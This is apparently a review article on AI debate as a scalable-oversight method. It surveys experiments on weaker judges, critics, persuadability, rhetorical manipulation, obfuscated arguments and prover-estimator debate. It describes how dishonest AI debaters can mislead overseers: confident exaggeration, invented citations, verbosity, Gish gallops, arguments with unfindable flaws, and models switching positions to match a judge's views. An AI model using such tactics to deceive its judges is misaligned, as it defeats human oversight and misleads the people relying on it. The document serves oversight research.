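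The same experiments partly support the persuasiveness version of the central claim. The researchers gave debaters Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. Every debater had a higher rating when it defended the right answer. The judge was also more accurate with stronger debaters on hidden-text tasks, but there was little sign of this on shared written questions. More persuasive debaters may therefore help mainly when the judge depends on them for evidence.

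### A critic that can agree

In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used newer models to revisit the case where the judge sees everything. The paper covers 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must produce an exact grid. Software can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

Each debate had four stages.

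1. A proposer wrote a solution.
2. A critic from the same model read it and decided whether to agree or disagree.
3. Both made two rounds of speeches, speaking simultaneously in each round.
4. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, with the same solution and no critic.

Because the critic could agree, nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. This makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer, but it also makes the critic more like a second examiner than an opponent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether an independent check helps a weaker judge, but weaker evidence about whether an honest debater can refute a determined liar.

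The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers of that type that the judge identifies with how often the judge is correct when it gives an answer that label. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

Changes in the table are in points of macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The last column shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves in the correct verdicts that were reviewed.

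| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change from consultancy to debate | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
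| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. The changes in the other two could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out gains of up to about three to five points.

In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Critics helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

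The judge's starting tendency also mattered. Without any argument, Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept solutions. The main effect of adding the critic's opening was to correct this reluctance. It made the judge 33 points more likely to accept right solutions, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept wrong ones.

Two later checks make the size of the benefit less certain. The original instructions for the programming tasks told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the larger Qwen judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When they kept the original instructions but used a judge as strong as the debaters, the advantage fell to 3.3 points, again because the judge did better after consultancy. A critic seems to help most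 when the judge would otherwise evaluate the solution poorly.

### When the criticism helped

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions distinguished the successful pairings of critic and judge. The critic had to classify solutions as right or wrong more accurately than a judge who saw only the solution. The judge also had to treat the criticism as a claim to check, rather than summarise it as testimony.

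All the debater models were better at checking solutions than producing them, but some pairings were still unsuccessful. In those pairings, the critic's classifications were about as good as the judge's own, so the judge had little to gain from them. The judge also did less checking itself when there was a critic. With gpt-oss, the share of reviewed verdicts that included the judge's own working fell from 82% to 31%.

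These conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. Both held in every successful pairing and neither held in the others, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Two of the three successes were on logic puzzles, where judges could solve far fewer problems on their own. Debater and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

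It is also unclear how much the judges' checking contributed. In the successful pairings, the judges' final scores were within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge who copied the critic's classifications would have done equally well. In a June 2026 update, the team reported that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without really checking them. Part of the drop may be because the questions that critics get wrong are likely to be harder.

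A judge that checks criticism has some protection against a dishonest critic, but one that copies it has none. Copying was fairly safe in these experiments because the critics' mistakes were mostly missed errors, and they seldom invented objections to correct solutions. Training that rewards a critic for winning could make copying less safe.

A judge's own checking can also introduce errors. The researchers sampled programming debates in which both debaters endorsed the same solution, which the judge accepted after the openings but rejected after the full debate. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes one containing arithmetic mistakes, and trusted it over both debaters.

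The June update added mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, of which five benefited from debate. The gpt-oss models benefited on mathematics but not on code. However, the gpt-oss judge did just as well on mathematics when it saw only the solution as when it saw a debate. Debate beat consultancy there because consultancy's one-sided defence made the judge worse.

The team also addressed the objection that its score, macro-F1, can favour a judge that accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if the judge is only guessing. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts 50% at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The team therefore calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, and is 50% for any judge that guesses. Debate still improved balanced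 accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes, so the choice of score didn't produce the benefit.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

To measure what rebuttals contributed, Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter debate in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Debate's benefit came from a different point of view and not simply from more argument. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't close the gap with debate, and it made the weakest judge perform worse.

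For labelling answers, this makes a single critique an attractive alternative to a longer debate. But it doesn't show that replies are unnecessary when a model is lying. The central claim is about refuting lies, and the critics rarely invented flaws, so the proposer had few lies to refute. The experiment also didn't train any of the models on the verdicts. If a critic learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the proposer's right of reply might matter much more.

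### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Defending a wrong answer isn't always lying, so Carro and colleagues (2025) compared arguments for positions that models did and didn't seem to believe. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers and treated those answers as beliefs. The models then debated before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

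All four models had higher Elo ratings and won more often in consultancy when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the central claim.

The judge's own opinions may also explain why the sincere side won more often. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose its usual side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, which is plausible for models with similar training, it would favor the sincere side even when that side's arguments were no better.

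A separate comparison makes this explanation more credible. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position the model believed and one against it. It usually rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence and attack the other side more. The researchers suggest that lying may require more elaborate arguments, as it can for people, but they don't know whether this holds for AI systems. Either way, a judge who rewarded the better-looking argument could have favoured the insincere side.

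The models also adapted their positions to the judge. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's beliefs and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched without the description. This is a concern for open consultancy and open debate, where a system's choice of answer is supposed to be evidence of which answer is true.

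Speaking order had a large effect. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said and had the last word. By Kovařík and Carey's test, such an effect of speaking order is a sign that the debates aren't being decided on the merits.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debaters speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously. This is compatible with judges preferring the second speaker. If the right answer comes second half the time, that preference helps in some debates and hurts in others, so average accuracy can stay about the same. Judges may also rely more on speaking order when a question has no factual answer.

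### What an advocate's win rate can show

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied AI judges in legal cases where no one could say which verdict was true. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference.

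They measured a judge's persuadability as the distance from that even split. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, it is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

A score of 0 means both advocates win equally often, and 0.5 means one always wins. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average across pairs, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

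If each case had a right answer, these figures would limit how accurate the judge could be, though they can't show how many verdicts were wrong. Suppose the stronger advocate represents the right side in 50 of 100 cases and wins 90. At least 40 of those wins must be for the wrong side, so the judge can be right in at most 60 cases. With a win rate of 71%, the limit is 79 cases. If the debaters are equally matched, as Irving and colleagues assume, this limit disappears, but the judge may still choose the wrong side.

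A judge can be right to follow the stronger advocate, since that advocate may have found a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having two copies of the same model argue against each other and giving one a summary of the arguments made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, so legal content had some effect.

Two law graduates only partly agreed with the AI judges about the quality of the arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments best, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o's worst, while the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an uncertain standard.

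A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The researchers checked for this by reversing the order of the two sides. In a separate test, they asked each judge to decide the case without arguments, then gave it one argument for the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after one opposing argument |
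|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (without reasoning) | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A low advocate win rate is reassuring only if the judge also gives consistent verdicts. GPT-5 nano's near-even split between two advocates makes it seem the least persuadable judge, but the split probably reflects confusion more than independence. It changed more than half its verdicts when the order changed, and it usually changed its verdict after a single opposing argument. Claude and Mistral had almost the same win rates for the strongest advocate, yet Claude was much more stable in both other tests.

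The Claude models showed another weakness when they heard one side at a time. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its earlier verdict and then had a user argue against that verdict, the share of changed verdicts rose from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They think having two advocates largely removes the problem, because the judge no longer has a single user's position to agree with.

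## Do confidence, fluency and length mislead judges in a debate?

Judges who can't check an argument's content have to rely on features they can observe, such as how confident the speaker sounds and how fluent and long the argument is. In experiments with a single AI persuader in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own answer. Falsehood was relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

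### When a cue is worth following

A judge can reasonably follow a cue, such as confidence, if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose an adviser claims to be certain about 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Hearing the claim doubles the odds that the answer is right, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 67%. If the adviser claims certainty about 80% of both, the judge should stay at 50%.

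Judges who rely on a cue can look competent as long as the cue tracks the truth. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes AI judges that compared answers about images and tended to favour the more informative answer. In one set of comparisons, the more informative answer was the worse one 32% of the time, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the set so that the more informative answer was worse half the time, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original set and 50% on the rebalanced one.

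Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how people use confidence and length as cues to whether a language model's answer is right. Their 301 participants read models' explanations of answers to exam and trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only about 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about reliability that was in the models' internal probabilities.

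In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model claimed to be and how much it wrote. The longest explanations were typically 64 to 115 words long. The shortest responses were about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more but weren't any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

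Expressions of confidence also raised trust, even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to how sure the model was. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's trust followed the model's accuracy more closely. But their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they distrusted. A debate judge is better placed, since distrusting one of two answers is a reason to choose the other.

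A debater who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate, so confident wording stops being informative. Debaters may also exaggerate without knowing it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models argued policy motions in 60 debates and privately estimated their chances of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. These estimates were about winning rather than truth, and the judges never saw them. But if arguing against an opponent makes both debaters more confident, a confident tone is unlikely to show the judge which of them is right.

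### Four ways of arguing about a culprit

A cue that misleads people when they hear only one speaker might lose its effect when an opponent argues the other side. Liu and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper on cognitive biases, using four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the full story and had to stick to its facts. The judge knew only what the debaters said. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, for six turns in all.

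Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which the researchers rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. They applied each of four manipulations to the true side and to the false side, in two versions, which made 68 debates across all the stories. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and received a small bonus for choosing the right culprit.

| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift toward that debater (percentage points) | 95% interval |
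|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Organises later arguments around the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relies on one of seven common errors of reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Adds another supporting reason and writes more | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

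Judges chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used a manipulation and 49.7% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap. The combined effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but none of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect by itself. The four effects are also too similar and imprecise to show which manipulation works best. None of the manipulations changed fluency alone, so their effects can't be attributed to it.

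Judges were poor at noticing what had influenced them. After their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported biased argument, as did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Judges who were familiar with the technique sided with the debater who used it as often as those who weren't. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time.

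Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognizing the manipulation may not have protected them, because the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and some judges may have found fault with a side they had already rejected. They also named the correct culprit about as often as the other judges (52% against 51%).

Concrete evidence sometimes outweighed other considerations. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's heels had left marks in a carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a suit with large pockets. Of the judges who cited physical evidence such as the marks, 29 of 34 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Across all the stories, however, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, so attention to evidence didn't make them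 immune to the manipulation.

### How far the result can be trusted

The 8.6-point figure estimates the effect of manipulations that had already worked on AI models. Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues showed every debate to six models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. Manipulations that weren't selected this way would probably have less effect. The selected ones are more like what a debater would produce if it tried several arguments and kept whichever worked.

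When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they kept the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. This limits how well the experiment tests the central claim. It shows that a rebuttal written for a different version of the argument doesn't cancel the effect of style, but it can't show what a good reply to the rewritten speeches would do.

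The task was also unusually hard. The researchers chose as the innocent suspect whoever readers of a mystery website had blamed most often. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, so a small influence could change many verdicts. In the researchers' statistical model, a manipulation multiplied the odds of choosing the manipulated side by about 1.4. If it had the same effect on judges who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, their accuracy would fall only to about 86%.

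In the verbosity manipulation, the longer version included an extra reason with supporting facts, which a sensible judge might give some weight, so it doesn't test length alone. Steyvers and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that length itself increases trust, although their participants heard only one speaker.

The results also show little sign that manipulation helped the first speaker. Judges chose the first speaker's side in 70.8% of plain debates, slightly more often than when that speaker used manipulation. But the second speaker's share rose from 29.2% in plain debates to 50.3% when the second speaker used manipulation. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so a small gain for the first speaker could have gone undetected.

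Michael and colleagues attributed few of the wrong verdicts in their human debates to rhetoric or style, perhaps because the judges could rely on verified quotations instead. But their review may have missed some of the effect, since judges are unlikely to record an influence they don't notice.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. On those same plain debates, the six AI models leaned toward the second speaker instead, siding with the first in only 9 of 24 verdicts. This fits the second-speaker preference that Carro and colleagues found in an AI judge.

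The human result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues had the true side always speak first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The gap could therefore reflect differences between the stories rather than speaking order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 51% in one of the stories where the true side spoke second and 29% in the other, a difference as large as the supposed effect of order. Running every debate in both orders would separate the two explanations.

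### Cues that sway AI judges

AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Wu and Aji in which AI judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Agarwal and Khanna tested five open-source models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, another defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt, and a third read both and chose. The judges sometimes picked the falsehood, often with high confidence.

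Agarwal and Khanna divided the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts, so that a confident mistake counts more than a hesitant one. If a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten and equally confident every time, the score is 30%. If its confidence is instead 0.9 when wrong and 0.6 when right, the score rises to 39%. A high score is a reason not to use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to keep.

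The researchers also varied the word limit from 30 to 300 words, always keeping it the same for both speakers. Most of the models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. Above that, some got worse while others stayed steady. Very short answers may give the judge too little to work with, and long ones may give a forceful speaker more room, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

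It also can't show that style was to blame, because only the false side argued persuasively. Nobody knows how the judges would have responded to a forceful defence of the truth, or to a neutral defence of the same misconception. Neither speaker could reply to the other. The models were also small, and Suttle and Lillis cite evidence that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade.

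In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared chat models from 2024 and 2026 as judges. They also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. They gave the judges pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. They then swapped the order or added a cue to one answer, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unchanged.

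Some of the older weaknesses have nearly disappeared. Swapping the order changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in every 100 for the two judges from 2024, but no more than 6 for any of the five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer chat models penalised it. But emotional language and invented citations affected the newer judges as much as the older ones.

Penalising a cue isn't necessarily safer than rewarding it, because a penalty does harm when the better answer has the cue, just as a reward does when the worse answer has it. For the cheaper models, adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised typical accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. Accuracy changed because the models turned against whichever answer had the citation, not because they became better or worse at judging the answers. Similarly, a judge who dislikes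 length will favour the false answer whenever the true one takes longer to explain.

These tests are good evidence that presentation affects AI judges, but they aren't debates and don't measure how often presentation makes a false answer win. In the tests of padding and emotional tone, both answers originally reached the correct result, and the "better" one was just clearer. The citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable.

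A judge that is able to check the facts can still be misled. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false assessment attributed to an expert. Although it had confirmed the decisive fact, it deferred to the expert and failed the work, giving it 0.70 where the other judge gave 0.99. This is a single example.

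### When noise becomes an advantage

Liu and colleagues' results show no sign that the manipulations worked better for falsehood than for truth. The researchers planned for about equal numbers of judges to see each kind of debate. If that happened, their counts imply that judges chose the true side about 60% of the time when that side used a manipulation and 43% when the false side did. In plain debates the figure was 51%. The gain and the loss were nearly equal, so average accuracy was the same with and without manipulation. In this experiment, then, the manipulations affected who won without favouring either truth or falsehood.

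The researchers created that balance by assigning the manipulations to both sides equally often. Real debaters would choose for themselves whether to use them. Suppose a judge picks the true side in 70% of debates without manipulations, and using one raises a side's chance of winning by nine percentage points.

| Who uses the manipulation | How often the true side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 70% |
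| One debater, chosen at random | 70% on average |
| Both, equally well | About 70% |
| Only the debater defending the false answer | 61% |

The third row assumes that the two effects cancel. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, since no debate had manipulation on both sides. If the effects do cancel, competition offers some protection. Each debater gains nine points by using the manipulation whatever its opponent does, so both have a reason to use it, and when both do, the merits of the case decide the outcome again.

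An honest debater can match some cues by writing at greater length, using technical terms correctly or returning to the facts in its opening. Other cues are available only to a debater willing to mislead, such as claiming more certainty than it has, citing an authority that doesn't exist or relying on reasoning it knows to be faulty. A judge swayed by these gives that debater an advantage, even if the judge responds to them in the same way whoever uses them. A debater who is right but only 80% sure is especially disadvantaged, because reporting its confidence accurately makes it sound weaker than an opponent who claims to be certain.

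The honest side's remaining defence is to expose the trick. It could ask what supports the opponent's certainty, or show that a technical phrase restates an ordinary fact. This uses part of its turn, and it works only if the judge accepts the point.

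## Is it cheaper to make a false argument than to refute it?

Exposing a falsehood takes words, and debaters have a limited number of them. In one respect this limit should favour the honest side, because under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing one faulty argument. A liar therefore has to protect every claim it makes, while its opponent can attack the weakest. For example, one counterexample can disprove a false generalisation.

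Everyday arguments suggest that making a false claim takes less effort than refuting it, since a one-sentence falsehood often needs a paragraph of rebuttal. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined an adage, now known as Brandolini's law, that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it.

Brandolini's law is an observation about public argument, not a measurement. Lying can take more effort when the opponent has the same evidence. In the debates about stories run by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater often took longer to write its speech, so the researchers showed judges the speeches only when both were ready, to keep the delay from revealing who was lying.

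### Twenty false claims and 150 words

Brandolini's law matters most when a speaker makes many false claims at once. In a Gish gallop, a speaker makes more weak or false claims than an opponent has time or space to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the tactic in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish, who was known for debating this way.

Suppose a debater makes 20 false claims in 150 words. Its opponent also has 150 words but needs 50 to refute each claim, so it can refute only three. If the judge counts unrefuted claims, 17 remain and the first debater wins. If the judge rejects any case that contains a proven falsehood, the opponent needs only one refutation and has 100 words left. Refuting a claim takes nearly seven times as many words as making it under either rule, but the rule determines who wins.

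The stricter rule can also punish honest debaters. If an honest debater makes 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. With three claims, the chance falls to 6%. Debaters who expect this rule therefore have a reason to make only the claims they need.

The better rule depends on how the claims support the answer. If the answer requires all 20 claims to be true, refuting one is enough to refute the answer. If each claim is a separate reason for the answer, refuting three leaves 17 others, some of which might be good.

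When an opponent refutes three of a debater's 20 claims, the judge learns less about the other 17 than if the three had been picked at random, because the opponent picks the claims that are easiest to refute. If the three were picked at random, refuting all of them would be a strong sign that most of the 20 were false. Had half of the 20 been true, the chance of picking three false ones would be only about 11%.

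Little is known about which rule human judges follow. In the persuasion experiments, speakers who made more checkable claims changed people's views more, which suggests that some judges may be closer to counting claims. However, nobody refuted the claims in those conversations.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A Gish galloper's opponent knows which claims are false and lacks only the space to prove it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a harder problem that arose when people debated physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question, so they needed the debaters' help.

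The debaters supported their answers with smaller claims. Each following round focused on one disputed claim, and the last round decided the winner. The researchers revised the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing what their words meant. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a faulty step that neither debater can find.

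A dishonest debater can build a false argument by repeatedly relying on claims whose truth neither side knows. Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic.

1. The debater has to defend a false answer, *F*. It picks a statement *A* that seems to both sides as likely to be true as false.
2. It claims that *A* is true, and that *A* implies *F*.
3. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the implication fails. If *A* is false, the first claim is the false one, because logicians count an implication with a false premise as true.
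4. The debater splits each claim into two in a similar way, using another uncertain statement each time.

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims, and only one is false. Both debaters may know that *F* is false, but neither knows where the argument goes wrong.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking a step at random will find the error 0.1% of the time, and checking 100 different steps will find it only 10% of the time. The honest debater can't tell the judge which step is wrong, only that each one has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

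An honest debater might be equally sure of each step in a sound argument. Its opponent can then claim there must be a mistake somewhere, without saying where. The judge hears the same dispute whether the argument is sound or flawed, and nearly every step it checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical example using RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater can show with a quick test that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why mistakes in the honest proof would be easier to find. They found the physics arguments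 harder to tell apart.

An honest debater may be unable to win with a short, clear argument of its own, because experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that they can't quickly explain to a layperson. In one pair of honest physics arguments, the debaters wrote out about 30 claims and still covered less than half of each argument. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

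AI systems may face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is too long to write down. Designers therefore want a debate to follow only one path through the argument, but that path is unlikely to reach a flaw that nobody can locate.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose it when it was wrong. Either the argument must be small enough to search, or its conclusion must hold even if the argument contains a few mistakes. This reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where an efficient judge uses random choices to check a proof written by an advocate. When the debaters have limited computing power, debate therefore loses much of the power it has in the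 2018 proof.

The physics debates show people can construct such arguments, but they don't show how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later said the honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

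More space for replies would help against a gallop but not much against an obfuscated argument.

| | Gish gallop | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Many | As few as one |
| Can the opponent find them? | Yes | No |
| What the opponent lacks | Space to reply | Time or computing power to search |
| Effect of rejecting any case with a proven falsehood | Favours the honest side | Little help, since nobody can prove which claim is false |

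### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

An opponent who can't find the flaw in an argument may still know how likely each part is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed a protocol around this idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover, Alice, proposes and defends an answer, while the estimator, Bob, only has to assign probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's chance of a small starting reward equals the probability that Bob gives to her answer.
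2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely the different combinations are.
4. If Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains. If they differ in the other direction, she loses. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
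5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to decide, the human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities, and Alice gains or loses according to his error.

The stakes rise each round, so a late gain can outweigh earlier losses.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer that depends on five subclaims all being true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the answer a probability of zero, so Alice doesn't get the starting reward. He then gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his first estimate.

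Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Suppose a person can immediately check whether the subclaim is true. If Alice says Bob's 80% is too low, she has an 80% chance of gaining 0.2 and a 20% chance of losing 0.8, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if she says it is too high. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim and would have succeeded only one time in five.

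*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can reasonably expect bugs without being able to point to one. They can express that doubt by assigning a low probability that the program is correct, and the program's author can gain only by showing that the doubt is misplaced.

### When a true argument looks fragile

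Bob could use the same probabilities dishonestly. Suppose Alice's answer is right and all five subclaims are true. Bob could give the answer a probability of zero and each subclaim 80%, insisting that exactly one is false. He would then be completely wrong about the answer but only 20 percentage points off on any subclaim, so Alice would gain little by exposing him.

The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. If each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

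When all five subclaims must be true, ρ is 5. If the conclusion needs only three of them and all five are true, ρ falls to 5/3. To deny that conclusion, Bob would have to claim that at least three subclaims were false, so he would be wrong by at least 60 points on one of them. Alice could pick that subclaim and win far more.

Stability also determines how many debates training would need. With *d* levels of subclaims, the number needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ*ᵈ*. For six levels, that factor is 15,625 if all five subclaims must be true at every level and about 21 if three are enough. In the first case, the factor equals the number of claims at the bottom of the argument, so the protocol would save almost nothing over checking random claims.

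Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can secure a positive expected reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument for the truth. They also prove that if she answers dishonestly, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her expected reward close to an amount proportional to how often her answers are right, whether or not the argument is stable. Unstable arguments therefore don't make lying worthwhile, but Alice may also get no reward for defending a truth that has no stable argument.

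Chen, Li and Xun found an error in the original proof and fixed it with a new definition of stability, which appears in the July 2026 version.

### What the protocol leaves unsolved

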